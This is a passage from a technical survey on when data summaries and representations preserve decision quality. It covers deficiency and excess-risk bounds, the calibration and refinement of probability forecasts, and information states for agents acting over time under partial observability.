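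The second signal carries about 35 times as much information as the first but has half the deficiency. The third carries nearly 700 times as much information as the first and has the same deficiency. Identifying one state among a million gives 20 bits, but it can reduce a loss between 0 and 1 by at most 1.

### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error has no upper limit, so the bound above doesn't cover it. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, derived a bound from mutual information that replaces the limit on the loss with a limit on how widely it varies. A variable U is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ² if

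log E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ σ²λ²/2 for every number λ

which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance σ². If the loss of an optimal rule meets this condition given the representation, both with and without knowledge of the state, the excess Bayes risk is at most

√( 2σ² I(θ; X | T) )

A loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ² = 1/4, which gives the earlier bound. Multiplying all losses by 1,000 multiplies σ by 1,000, so σ reflects the size of the stakes.

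Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, extended this in two ways. The representation may be a noisy version of the data instead of a function of them, and other measures of the distance between distributions can take the place of relative entropy. One version uses the Rényi divergence D_α, a family of distances that approaches relative entropy as α approaches 1:

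√( (2E[σ²]/α) · D_α )

where E[σ²] is the average of σ², which may vary with the state as long as this average is finite. The term D_α compares P(x | θ, t) with P(x | t), averaged over θ and t, and α lies between 0 and 1. The proof again replaces the real data with data redrawn from the representation. In Omanwar and colleagues' numerical examples, these bounds are tighter than the one from mutual information for some values of α. All of them are upper limits, so a large value doesn't show that a representation is bad.

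### Training a representation for every task

In *Le Cam meets LeCun*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2014) study whether a network could learn a nearly lossless representation from unlabelled data before anyone chooses the state and the loss. They fix only the overall distribution of the data X. The features have quality ε if they increase the Bayes risk by at most ε for every state, experiment, prior and loss consistent with that distribution. Their losses run from −1 to 1, so their ε is twice what it would be for losses from 0 to 1.

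The hardest task is reconstructing X itself. Features have quality ε if and only if some decoder recovers the exact input from them with an error rate of at most ε/2. This is a reason to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It also supports training in layers, because the reconstruction error of a stack of layers is at most the sum of the layers' errors.

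Covering every state is a demanding requirement. For the three coin flips, the count is sufficient for decisions about the coin, but a decoder that sees a count of one or two must guess among three sequences. With both coins equally likely, it fails 3/8 of the time. Van Rooyen and Williamson give a similar example with readings from a bell curve, where the average is sufficient for the unknown mean but the readings have no structure that would allow general compression. Exact recovery is also a strict standard for images, since a reconstruction with one wrong pixel counts as a failure. Van Rooyen and Williamson report no empirical tests, and they suggest in their conclusion looking at restricted sets of losses and experiments instead.

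Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, trained networks with a quantity that they call deficiency, though it differs from Le Cam's. A noisy encoder turns the input X into a representation Z, and a decoder turns Z into probabilities for the label Y. Their deficiency is the relative entropy between the true label probabilities and the decoder's, averaged over inputs, with the best possible encoder. It equals the excess log loss from using that decoder, so it concerns only log loss rather than all losses.

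It can also be zero when the representation has lost information. In their example, Y is a fair bit, X shows Y five sixths of the time and is otherwise blank, and Z also blanks out a fifth of the visible values of X. In both X and Z, a visible symbol determines Y and a blank leaves even odds. A decoder that reads Z therefore works equally well on X, and the deficiency is zero. But Z is blank more often, so it carries 1/6 of a bit less information about Y. The measure depends on what the decoder infers about Y from each symbol, while Le Cam's also depends on how often each symbol occurs.

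The training method is a small change to an existing one, the variational information bottleneck, which rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the information that Z keeps about X. The older method averages the log loss over random draws of Z, while the new one averages the predicted probabilities over several draws and then takes the log loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy with a representation of 256 numbers barely changed, from 98.7% with one draw to 98.8% with twelve. When the representation had only two numbers, accuracy rose from 96.3% with one draw to 97.9% with six. At one setting, the network trained with twelve draws kept about 50 fewer bits of information about the image but just as much about the digit.

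Banerjee and Montúfar also tested the networks on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The new variants' error was 84% to 94% of the older method's on damaged digits, but 97% to 101% on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. Banerjee and Montúfar suggest that the extra draws may work like additional training data, which would explain the gain without sufficiency. The experiments tested only classification, so they don't show how useful the representations would be for other decisions.

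### Testing whether a representation is good enough

It is easier to show from a sample that the deficiency is large than to show that it is small. Any single decision problem on which the representation does worse gives a lower bound, but an upper bound requires a simulator that works in every state. When there are few states and few possible observations, the probabilities fit in a small table and can be estimated. If each estimated distribution of the data is within η of the truth, the estimated deficiency is off by at most 2η. With photographs, hardly any observation occurs twice, so the table's entries can't be estimated this way.

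Researchers then search only the simulators that a particular network can express. They also replace total variation with a proxy that is easier to estimate, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of certain functions in two samples. *Le Cam Distortion* acknowledges that any guarantee then depends on whether the restricted set contains the best simulator and whether the estimate converges. Restricting the simulators can make the deficiency look too large, while a proxy that misses a difference can make it look too small.

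Sometimes a proof can establish that a deficiency is positive without a sample. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) study conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past prediction errors to construct a range that contains the next outcome with, for example, 90% probability. They prove that such rank-based summaries generally have positive deficiency with respect to the full data. Using the summary instead of the full data therefore gives worse results in at least one bounded decision problem, though not necessarily much worse. They recommend using these ranges as a final check on a prediction, and keeping a full predictive distribution for any later step that must update or reuse it.

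Györfi and colleagues (2023) also give a test of whether a representation is lossless for every loss function. The test is strongly consistent, meaning that with probability 1 it makes only finitely many errors as the sample grows.

For a single loss, one can estimate the excess risk directly. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2024), in *Distribution-free tests for lossless feature selection in classification and regression*, test whether dropping some of the input's features raises the lowest possible error rate or squared error. They estimate the difference between the lowest errors with and without those features from the labels of nearby examples, because separate estimates of the two can converge very slowly when there are many features. They accept the smaller set of features if the estimated difference is at most log n/√n, where n is the number of examples. This threshold does not depend on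 the number of features.

Under mild smoothness conditions, both kinds of error become rare as n grows. But the threshold is about 0.09 for 10,000 examples and 0.014 for a million, so a set of features that raises the error rate by five percentage points can easily pass with 10,000 examples. No test can avoid this problem entirely, because the chance of missing a harm can fall arbitrarily slowly unless the harm has a known minimum size.

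Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, studies the cost to an agent of finding out whether its own representation is adequate. A representation is *adequate* in an environment if it is decision-sufficient for that environment's probabilities and loss. The agent knows a finite list of possible environments and whether the representation is adequate in each, but not which environment it is in. Each action gives evidence and has a cost. The agent must eventually declare the representation adequate or inadequate, with error probability at most δ.

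As δ shrinks, the lowest expected cost grows like C log(1/δ), where C is the minimum cost of a mix of actions that gives, on average, one nat of evidence against every environment with the opposite answer. For example, suppose an agent identifies each coin's type using only the majority of three flips, and both kinds of error carry equal loss. The majority is adequate if the two types are equally common, but not if only one coin in ten is heads-heavy. Suppose these are the only two possible environments and each coin inspection costs 1 unit. If the types are in fact equally common, each inspection gives about 0.51 nats of evidence against the alternative, on average. Certifying adequacy with a 1% chance of error then costs about log(100)/0.51, or 9 units.

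The certificate is easy to obtain because the agent starts with a lot of knowledge, including a list of possible environments. If two environments produce identical evidence but have different answers, no amount of testing can show which answer is correct. Huang also notes that the method is not a distribution-free test of a learned representation, for which no such list exists.

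## Probability forecasts: calibration and refinement

Weather services, medical risk models and many classifiers reduce their data to one announced probability, which, unlike a count of heads, a user can apparently act on directly. Blackwell's theorem assumes that the user knows how the announced probabilities relate to the state and can process them in any way. A user who takes them at face value also needs them to be calibrated.

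### The forecaster as an experiment

Suppose a forecaster repeatedly announces the probability x of some event, such as rain. The state is whether the event happens, and the announcement is the observation. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a forecaster by two functions: ν(x) is how often the forecaster announces x, and ρ(x) is how often the event happens when they do. If μ is the overall frequency of the event, the experiment's table is

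P(x | event) = ρ(x)ν(x)/μ

P(x | no event) = (1 − ρ(x))ν(x)/(1 − μ)

A forecaster is *calibrated* if ρ(x) = x for every x they announce, so that it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A forecaster who announces the base rate μ every day is calibrated but gives no new information to a user who already knows μ. Perfect forecasts, which announce only 0 or 1 and are always right, are also calibrated.

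A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who can randomize can drive the calibration error towards zero whatever the outcomes are. Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that calibration is the wrong test of expertise.

*Refinement* compares calibrated forecasters by how well they separate cases. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if some table h(y | x) turns A's forecasts into calibrated forecasts with the same frequencies as B's:

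Σₓ h(y | x) ν_A(x) = ν_B(y)

Σₓ h(y | x) x ν_A(x) = y ν_B(y)

This is Blackwell's order. Dividing the second equation by μ gives the garbling condition for the state in which the event happens. Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by 1 − μ gives the same condition for the state in which it does not.

After three flips of the coin from the drawer, two forecasters announce the probability that it is heads-heavy. One uses the count of heads and announces 1/28, 1/4, 3/4 or 27/28. The other uses only the majority and announces 5/32 or 27/32. Both are calibrated because they announce posterior probabilities. The table h maps 3/4 and 27/28 to 27/32, and 1/28 and 1/4 to 5/32, so the count forecaster is more refined.

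With its sign reversed, QuantEcon's condition on concave measures of uncertainty becomes a test of how spread out the forecasts are. A is at least as refined as B exactly when, for every convex function c,

Σₓ c(x) ν_A(x) ≥ Σₓ c(x) ν_B(x)

Mathematicians call this the *convex order*. To check it, we only need to compare Börgers's average shortfall below each threshold t. DeGroot and Fienberg show that if forecasters choose from a finite list of probabilities, only thresholds on that list matter. For the coins, the count's shortfall exceeds the majority's by 27/1024 at t = 5/32 and t = 27/32, and the two are equal for every t between 1/4 and 3/4.

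### Splitting a score in two

Proper scores combine calibration and refinement in one number. Let L(ρ, x) be the expected loss from announcing x when the event has probability ρ. Its lowest value is H(ρ) = L(ρ, ρ), and D(ρ, x) = L(ρ, x) − H(ρ) is the excess from announcing something else. On the occasions when the forecaster announces x, the event has frequency ρ(x), so the average loss is D(ρ(x), x) + H(ρ(x)). Averaging over all announcements gives

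expected score = Σₓ ν(x) D(ρ(x), x) + Σₓ ν(x) H(ρ(x))

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second is the refinement term, which is lower for a more refined forecaster because H is concave. Under the Brier score, D is (ρ − x)² and H is ρ(1 − ρ). The count forecaster's expected score is 27/224, or 0.1205, and the majority forecaster's is 135/1024, or 0.1318. Both calibration terms are zero, so the whole difference comes from the information the majority forecaster loses.

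Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, splits the refinement term into H(μ) minus the average of D(ρ(x), μ). H(μ) is the score for always announcing the base rate, here 0.25. The average is the *resolution*, which measures how far the event frequencies lie from the base rate. It is 0.1295 for the count and 0.1182 for the majority. Bröcker proves that if one forecaster is sufficient for another, the first has at least as high a resolution under every strictly proper score, even if neither is calibrated. The first forecaster can still have a worse total score if they are worse calibrated.

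When neither forecaster is more refined, their ranking can depend on the score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated forecasters and an event that happens half the time. The first always announces 1/5 or 4/5. The second announces 1/2 in 60% of cases and 0 or 1 in the rest, where it is always right. These are again a flip channel and an erasure channel. The second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better), but the first does slightly better on the spherical score, which is also strictly proper.

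A low calibration term also doesn't show whether a forecaster used all the available information. Someone who saw the count but announced only 5/32 or 27/32 would still be perfectly calibrated. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls the gap between the information available and the information used *grouping loss*. In this example, it is 0.0113 under the Brier score.

### Every score is a mixture of decisions

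Proper scores for yes-or-no events can be interpreted in terms of decisions. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) starts with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it leaves her 3 units of utility better off if it rains and 2 units worse off if it stays dry, so she should take it if the probability of rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 2/5. Any choice between two actions, if neither is better in both states, reduces in this way to one of Sharma's threshold problems, with the losses t and 1 − t multiplied by a stake, which is 5 here.

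Now suppose that she doesn't yet know which decision she will face. Let m(t) be the probability density of threshold t multiplied by the expected stake at that threshold. If she relies on the forecast x and the event happens, she has failed to act at every threshold above x. If it doesn't happen, she has acted needlessly at every threshold below x. Her expected losses are

S(x, 1) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt

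S(x, 0) = ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt

This pair is a proper score, and apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and its general version to Mark Schervish in 1989. With m(t) = 2, the integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which give the Brier score. The spherical score weights thresholds near 1/2 most heavily, so it suits someone who mainly has to guess whether the event will happen.

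The mixture also explains the Brier gap between the two coin forecasters. The majority forecaster's users lose more than the other forecaster's users only at thresholds between 1/28 and 1/4 and between 3/4 and 27/28. Plotted against the threshold, the extra loss forms two triangles, each with a base of 3/14 and a height of 27/1024. Their total area is 0.00565. Since m is 2, the Brier gap is twice that area, or 0.0113.

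A *Murphy curve* plots a forecaster's average loss at each threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) extends these curves to forecasts of quantities. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule. Unlike refinement, this comparison also covers miscalibrated forecasters, because it assumes that users act on the announced numbers.

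### Information and its labels

Suppose a forecaster knows the count of heads but announces 1 minus the true posterior. Each announcement still corresponds to exactly one count, so as an experiment this forecaster is as good as the honest one. A user who knows about the reversal can undo it and lose nothing, but one who believes the announced numbers names the wrong coin 27 times out of 32. The refinement term of the Brier score is still 0.1205, but the calibration term is 0.5179. The total is 0.6384, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 1/2.

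Sufficiency therefore assumes that the user can recalibrate the forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg show that replacing each announcement x with ρ(x) removes the calibration term and leaves the refinement term unchanged. Foster and Hart find that the same replacement is best for every proper score. Recalibrating requires either knowing how the forecaster works or having a long enough record to estimate ρ(x).

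The difference matters in practice. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The last column of this table is the score minus the calibration term.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
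| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Dublin forecasts have the worst score as announced, but after recalibration they are better than the Korean ones and about level with the Belgian ones. Without recalibration, the choice between Dublin and Korea depends on the decision, because Dublin's Murphy curve is lower for thresholds up to about 0.30 and Korea's is lower above 0.50. Under log loss the Korean score is infinite, because the agency assigned zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

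Dimitriadis and colleagues estimated the recalibrated probabilities from the same outcomes they used for scoring, so these probabilities score somewhat better than they would on new outcomes. Their method also assumes that the event frequency never falls as the announced probability rises. It would therefore merge all the reversed coin forecaster's announcements into one and give a resolution of zero, even though the forecaster discarded no information.

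### Guarantees for users who don't recalibrate

Foster and Hart define the *regret* of a user who takes forecasts at face value as the loss the user could have avoided by applying the best fixed rule from announcements to actions, chosen in hindsight. Chen and Waggoner's construction turns any decision problem into a proper score, and the user's regret equals the calibration term under that score. A forecasting procedure is therefore calibrated in the long run if and only if average regret tends to zero for every such user with bounded utility.

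Foster and Hart also show that it is enough to check calibration under the quadratic score, which extends the Brier score to any number of outcomes. If the quadratic score's calibration term is K, the regret under any other bounded proper score is at most M√K, where M is an upper bound on how far changing the forecast can move the vector of losses, which has one entry per outcome.

Full calibration can be hard to reach. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in 2021 that if an adversary may choose the outcomes, the gaps between predicted and actual numbers of events, summed over the different announced probabilities, must grow at least as fast as T^0.528 over T forecasts. Several weaker guarantees are not subject to this bound.

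**U-calibration**, which Robert Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures each user's regret only against the best single action in hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest regret among all users whose losses lie in a fixed range. Their main theorem gives a procedure for forecasting yes-or-no events with a total error that grows only like √T over T forecasts, so the average regret vanishes for all these users at once.

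Doing at least as well as any fixed action is a weak benchmark. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.6 after a majority of heads and 0.4 after a majority of tails. These forecasts meet the benchmark for every user. But a user with a threshold of 0.7 never acts and has an expected loss of 0.15, when acting after every 0.6 would have reduced it to 0.078. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu showed in 2024 that forecasters of yes-or-no events can meet a stronger benchmark. Their procedure keeps total regret against the best rule from announcements to actions to about √T log T. The T^0.528 barrier applies to the gaps in the probabilities, not to the losses from decisions.

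Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed **decision calibration** in 2021 for events with many possible outcomes. With ten outcomes and probabilities rounded to tenths, there are 92,378 possible forecasts, and full calibration requires each one to match the frequencies of the outcomes that follow it. Decision calibration instead groups forecasts by the action a user would take. For every user in a chosen collection, the average forecast in each group must match the actual outcome frequencies.

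These users then can't gain by replacing one action with another throughout a group of forecasts. If action a has an expected loss no higher than action b's under every forecast in the group, the same is true under their average, because expected loss is linear in the probabilities. Since the average forecast is correct, a was at least as good as b over the group. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for approximate decision calibration grows polynomially with the numbers of outcomes and actions, while full calibration can need exponentially many in the number of outcomes.

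The guarantee does not extend to users outside the collection. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and the event always happens after 0.6 but only 40% of the time after 0.8. A user with a threshold of 1/2 acts both times, and the average forecast of 0.7 matches how often the event happens. A user with a threshold of 0.7 acts only after 0.8, when they should act only after 0.6. For a yes-or-no event, decision calibration at every threshold implies full calibration, because users with thresholds just below and just above an announced value act differently only after that announcement.

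Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced **omniprediction** in 2022. Given a family of losses and a class of rules that map inputs, such as a patient's chart, to actions, a forecaster that uses the same inputs is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, acting on its forecast does at least as well as the best rule in the class, up to a small error.

The main theorem is that *multicalibration* is sufficient for all convex losses with bounded slope. Among the occasions when a multicalibrated forecaster gives the same forecast, its errors are uncorrelated with every rule in the class. Training one requires repeatedly finding rules that do correlate with the remaining errors, which can be as hard as learning the best rule. However, covering many losses can add little regret. In 2025 Princewill Okoroafor, Robert Kleinberg and Michael Kim gave an online method for a finite class of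 N rules whose total regret over T rounds is about √(T log N) for all losses with bounded slope, close to the best possible rate for one loss.

An omnipredictor need not preserve everything in the input. If every rule in the class uses only the first of the three coin flips, a forecaster who announces 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails is an omnipredictor for every loss. People who rely on this forecast name the wrong coin 1/4 of the time, compared with 5/32 for people who use the number of heads.

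Foster and Hart's 2026 paper gives a stronger guarantee when the competing information is a signal with finitely many values, such as another forecaster's announcements. Their procedure, *complete calibeating*, runs a separate calibration procedure for each value of the signal. In the long run, no user with bounded utility could do better with any rule that combines the signal and the new forecast than with the new forecast alone.

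Foster and Hart's bound on average regret grows with the number of signal values multiplied by the number of permitted forecasts. With four signal values and 15 permitted forecasts of a yes-or-no event, and losses scaled so that M is 1, the bound is about 0.35 after 10,000 rounds and 0.07 after a million.

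## Acting over time: what a summary of the past must preserve

Someone who uses a rain forecast decides once, and taking an umbrella does not change the weather. A robot, or a doctor treating a chronic illness, acts repeatedly, and each action can affect the situation and what the agent observes next. The data are the whole history of observations and actions, which grows with every step. An agent with limited memory has to replace this history with a summary that supports future decisions as well as the current one.

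### The belief state

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step the environment is in a hidden state s. The agent takes an action a and earns a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ and produces an observation y, with probability P(s′, y | s, a). The agent tries to maximize its expected total discounted reward, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

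The *belief state* b is the posterior over the current hidden state, given the history. After action a and observation y, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) P(s′, y | s, a) / P(y | b, a)

where the denominator is the sum of the numerator over all s′. A coin keeps its bias from flip to flip, but a hidden state can move, so the update has to follow it as well as weigh the new evidence.

Karl Johan Åström showed in 1965 that the belief is enough for optimal control. The belief determines the expected reward of each action and the probability of each next observation. Together with the action and the observation, it also determines the next belief. Two histories with the same belief therefore have the same prospects under any plan, and the best attainable value V satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

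V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_y P(y | b, a) V(b′) ]

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the value of acting optimally from whichever belief the next observation produces.

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard test problem called Tiger. One of two doors hides a treasure, and the other hides a tiger. The agent can open a door, with a reward of 10 for the treasure or a penalty of 100 for the tiger, or it can listen for a noisy clue, with a penalty of 1. Suppose that each clue names the treasure door 85% of the time, that the game ends when a door opens, and that γ is 1. The belief then depends only on the lead, which is how many more clues favour one door than the other.

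| Lead | Probability that the favoured door hides the treasure | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | Listen | 5.16 |
| 1 | 0.850 | Listen | 6.16 |
| 2 | 0.970 | Listen | 7.84 |
| 3 | 0.995 | Open the favoured door | 9.40 |

With a lead of two, opening the door has an expected reward of 6.68. Listening gives a reward of −1 and produces either a lead of three, worth 9.40, with probability 0.829, or a lead of one, worth 6.16. Its value is therefore −1 + 0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × 6.16, or 7.84, so the agent should listen. With a lead of three, the agent should stop listening, because another clue would bring the total to at most −1 + 10 = 9, which is less than the 9.40 expected from opening the door now.

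### Two conditions for an information state

The lead is a simpler summary than the belief, and it works just as well. Subramanian and colleagues define the general class of such summaries. Let Hₜ be the history at step t, and let Zₜ be a function of it. Then Zₜ is an *information state* if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

1. It predicts the expected reward: E[Rₜ | Hₜ, Aₜ] = E[Rₜ | Zₜ, Aₜ].
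2. It predicts its own next value: P(Zₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Aₜ) = P(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ).

An agent that keeps an information state can act as well as one that keeps the whole history. The proof works backward from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, so the first condition is enough. At an earlier step t, suppose the best value from the next step onward depends only on Zₜ₊₁. By the second condition, Zₜ predicts that value as well as the history does. Adding the immediate reward shows the value of each action at step t also depends only on Zₜ.

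The second condition alone is trivial to meet. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) points out that a constant summary predicts itself perfectly.

Many problems have an information state much simpler than the belief. One of Subramanian and colleagues' examples is a machine whose wear can be seen only by inspecting it. The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then together form an information state. The owner can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears out, although the best maintenance schedule depends on that rate. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the posterior mean of the hidden state is enough.

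An information state must contain more than is needed to choose the current action. In Tiger, listening is the best action when the lead is zero, one or two. An agent that remembered only "keep listening" would choose correctly at each of these leads but could not determine when to stop.

### A cue and a corridor

Suppose an arrow at the start of a maze points left or right with equal probability. The agent then walks five steps along a corridor to a junction. It gets a reward of 1 for turning the way the arrow pointed and 0 for turning the other way. The agent always sees its position, but it sees the arrow only at the start.

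At every step before the junction, the best action is to go forward, regardless of which way the arrow pointed. A memory that keeps only what the current action requires can therefore discard the arrow's direction at once. The agent then has to guess at the junction, and its expected reward falls from 1 to 1/2.

The two conditions rule this memory out. At the junction, the first condition requires the memory to distinguish a left arrow from a right arrow, because the arrow determines the reward for each turn. One step earlier, the second condition requires the memory to predict its own value at the junction, so it must already distinguish the two arrows. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the one where the arrow appears.

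*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a formula for the memory an agent needs to copy an expert's current action. The formula groups hidden states that look the same and in which the expert acts the same way. The memory required is the entropy of the group, given the current observation. In this corridor, the agent needs zero bits before the junction and one bit at it. But a memory that the agent updates only from its previous value and new observations must hold the bit all the way to the junction.

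The data-processing inequality extends this to imperfect agents. Each value of the memory is a garbling of the one before, combined with observations unrelated to the arrow, so information about the arrow cannot increase. An agent that turns correctly 90% of the time must carry at least 0.53 bits about the arrow through every step of the corridor.

An agent can avoid this requirement in two ways. If it can reread its whole history, it doesn't need to keep the arrow in a summary. Ni and colleagues note that recurrent networks update a summary step by step, while Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not. The agent can also store the arrow's direction outside itself. If the corridor is wide enough, it can walk on the left after a left arrow and on the right after a right arrow, then use its position to tell which way to turn.

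*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) trained recurrent networks on a similar maze of length 50. The mutual information between the networks' internal values and the belief rose during training, as did their rewards. The types of network that earned higher rewards also carried more information about the belief.

### What different summaries keep

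The cue now also has a colour, red or blue, which does not affect the reward. A lamp halfway along the corridor shows the same colour. After turning, the agent sees whether it has found the prize. The table shows the least that a summary must keep, in addition to the agent's current observation, to preserve each quantity.

| What the summary preserves | Arrow, in the corridor | Arrow, at the junction | Colour, before the lamp | Colour, after the lamp |
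|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about arrow and colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictions of future observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The two information-state conditions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Value of each action | No | Yes | No | No |
| Best action | No | Yes | No | No |
| Value of the best action | No | No | No | No |

The second row describes a *predictive state representation*, which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s. It replaces beliefs about hidden states with answers to questions about possible experiences, such as "If I go forward twice, how likely am I to see a red lamp?" A fixed set of these questions is enough if their answers determine the probability of every other sequence of observations, whatever actions the agent takes. An agent can learn such a representation from experience without knowing what the hidden states are.

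The belief can contain details that no future observation would reveal. In an example from *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026), the agent's first action sets the probabilities of two hidden bits, each of which is 1 with probability 1/4 or 3/4. The agent then observes the first bit, which is also its reward, and never learns anything about the second. The four actions lead to four different beliefs but only two different predictions about what the agent will observe.

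Predictions of observations can also omit information the agent needs, because the agent may not observe its reward. If the agent never finds out whether it turned correctly, the arrow doesn't help predict anything it will see, but still determines the best turn.

Ni and colleagues prove a ranking for summaries that also predict reward. If such a summary can be updated from its previous value and predicts the next observation, it is an information state, and every information state preserves the value of each action. Neither converse holds. In the corridor, going forward has the same value for both arrows, so a summary that preserves only action values may merge the arrows until the junction. Ni and colleagues also prove that a summary that preserves action values is an information state if it meets the second information-state condition, predicting its own next value. Such a summary also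 predicts reward, because an action's expected reward is its value minus the discounted value expected afterwards.

Preserving the best action requires less information than preserving the value of each action. In the Tiger problem, leads of zero, one and two have the same best action but different action values.

Serving many goals need not require the full belief either. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) considers a choice between two actions, each of which leads to an uncertain point in the plane, X₁ or X₂. The cost is the squared distance from that point to a goal g. The difference between the two expected costs is

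E|X₁|² − E|X₂|² − 2g · (E[X₁] − E[X₂])

The first two terms combine into one number, and the difference between the means has two coordinates. These three numbers are enough to choose the better action for every goal, however many hidden states there are.

### Preserving values without preserving actions

The last two rows of the table matter in robotics. In some systems, a planner chooses nearby subgoals and a controller chooses the movements to reach them. The planner sends the controller a compressed code for each subgoal, and designers often train this code to predict values. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a code can omit information the controller needs.

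Let S be the current state, G the goal, A the optimal action and V the optimal value. A code Z, computed from S and G, is

- **value-sufficient** if I(V; G | S, Z) = 0
- **action-sufficient** if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

In each case, the goal adds no information about the quantity once the state and the code are known.

Suppose an agent on the integer line moves one step left or right at a time and must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The distance to the goal determines the optimal value. But a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right are at the same distance and require opposite moves, so the distance is value-sufficient but not action-sufficient. The direction of the goal is action-sufficient but not value-sufficient, because it determines the best move but not how many steps remain.

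Hyeon and colleagues tested many codes in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent moves two cubes, which is small enough for them to calculate both kinds of information loss exactly. Success depended much more on preserving the best action than on preserving the value. They then used simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark to compare value-trained codes with codes trained together with the controller to predict actions.

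| Task | Success with value-trained code | Success with action-trained code |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Cubes seen through a camera | 5% | 53% |

Sufficiency doesn't fully explain these results. Giving the controller the uncompressed subgoal loses no information, yet the success rate was only 27% with two cubes and 23% with three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes subgoals harder for the planner to predict. A method without a separate planner did best with two cubes, at 69%.

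The values in this result are those of the best action. A code that preserved the value of every action would also preserve which action is best. The controller has an easier task than the agent in the corridor, because the planner can send it a new code when the situation changes. An action-sufficient memory could still drop the arrow before the junction.

### Bellman-sufficient representations

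Xu (2026), in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, defines a summary that need not contain any posterior. For each possible environment, a *Bellman-sufficient* summary must determine four things:

1. the available actions
2. the probabilities of the next observation after each action
3. the loss from each action
4. how to update the summary after the next observation

The Bellman equation for that environment then needs nothing else from the history.

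Because these conditions treat each environment as known, a Bellman-sufficient summary can be much coarser than the belief. Suppose an agent can either pay to flip the coin from the drawer or say which coin it is. Given which coin it is, the chance of heads and the loss from each answer don't depend on the history. A blank memory therefore meets all four conditions, although an agent that doesn't know which coin it has needs the count of heads and tails.

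Xu adds a requirement for calculations that average over environments, which the blank memory does not meet. The analyst chooses a target, such as the identity of the coin or the best action. Once the summary is known, the rest of the history must not change the posterior for the target, or the predictions and losses given each value of the target.

Under the same requirement, an agent that chooses repeatedly among slot machines with normally distributed payouts should record both the average payout from each machine and the number of times it has played that machine, because an average over two plays is weaker evidence than the same average over 200. When no smaller summary is available, Xu suggests keeping the full posterior over environments together with the observable situation, which works for a broad class of Markov models.

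### Approximate information states

Subramanian and colleagues also allow both information-state conditions to hold approximately. Suppose the agent's memory predicts the expected reward to within ε, and predicts the distribution of its own next value to within a total variation distance of δ. The agent plans as if these predictions were correct. Its total discounted reward is then lower than the best possible by at most

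2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γ δ · span(V)]

where span(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the agent's approximate plan. The bound resembles Le Cam's deficiency, with small errors that add up over time. The factor of 2 appears because the agent may overrate the action it takes and underrate the best one.

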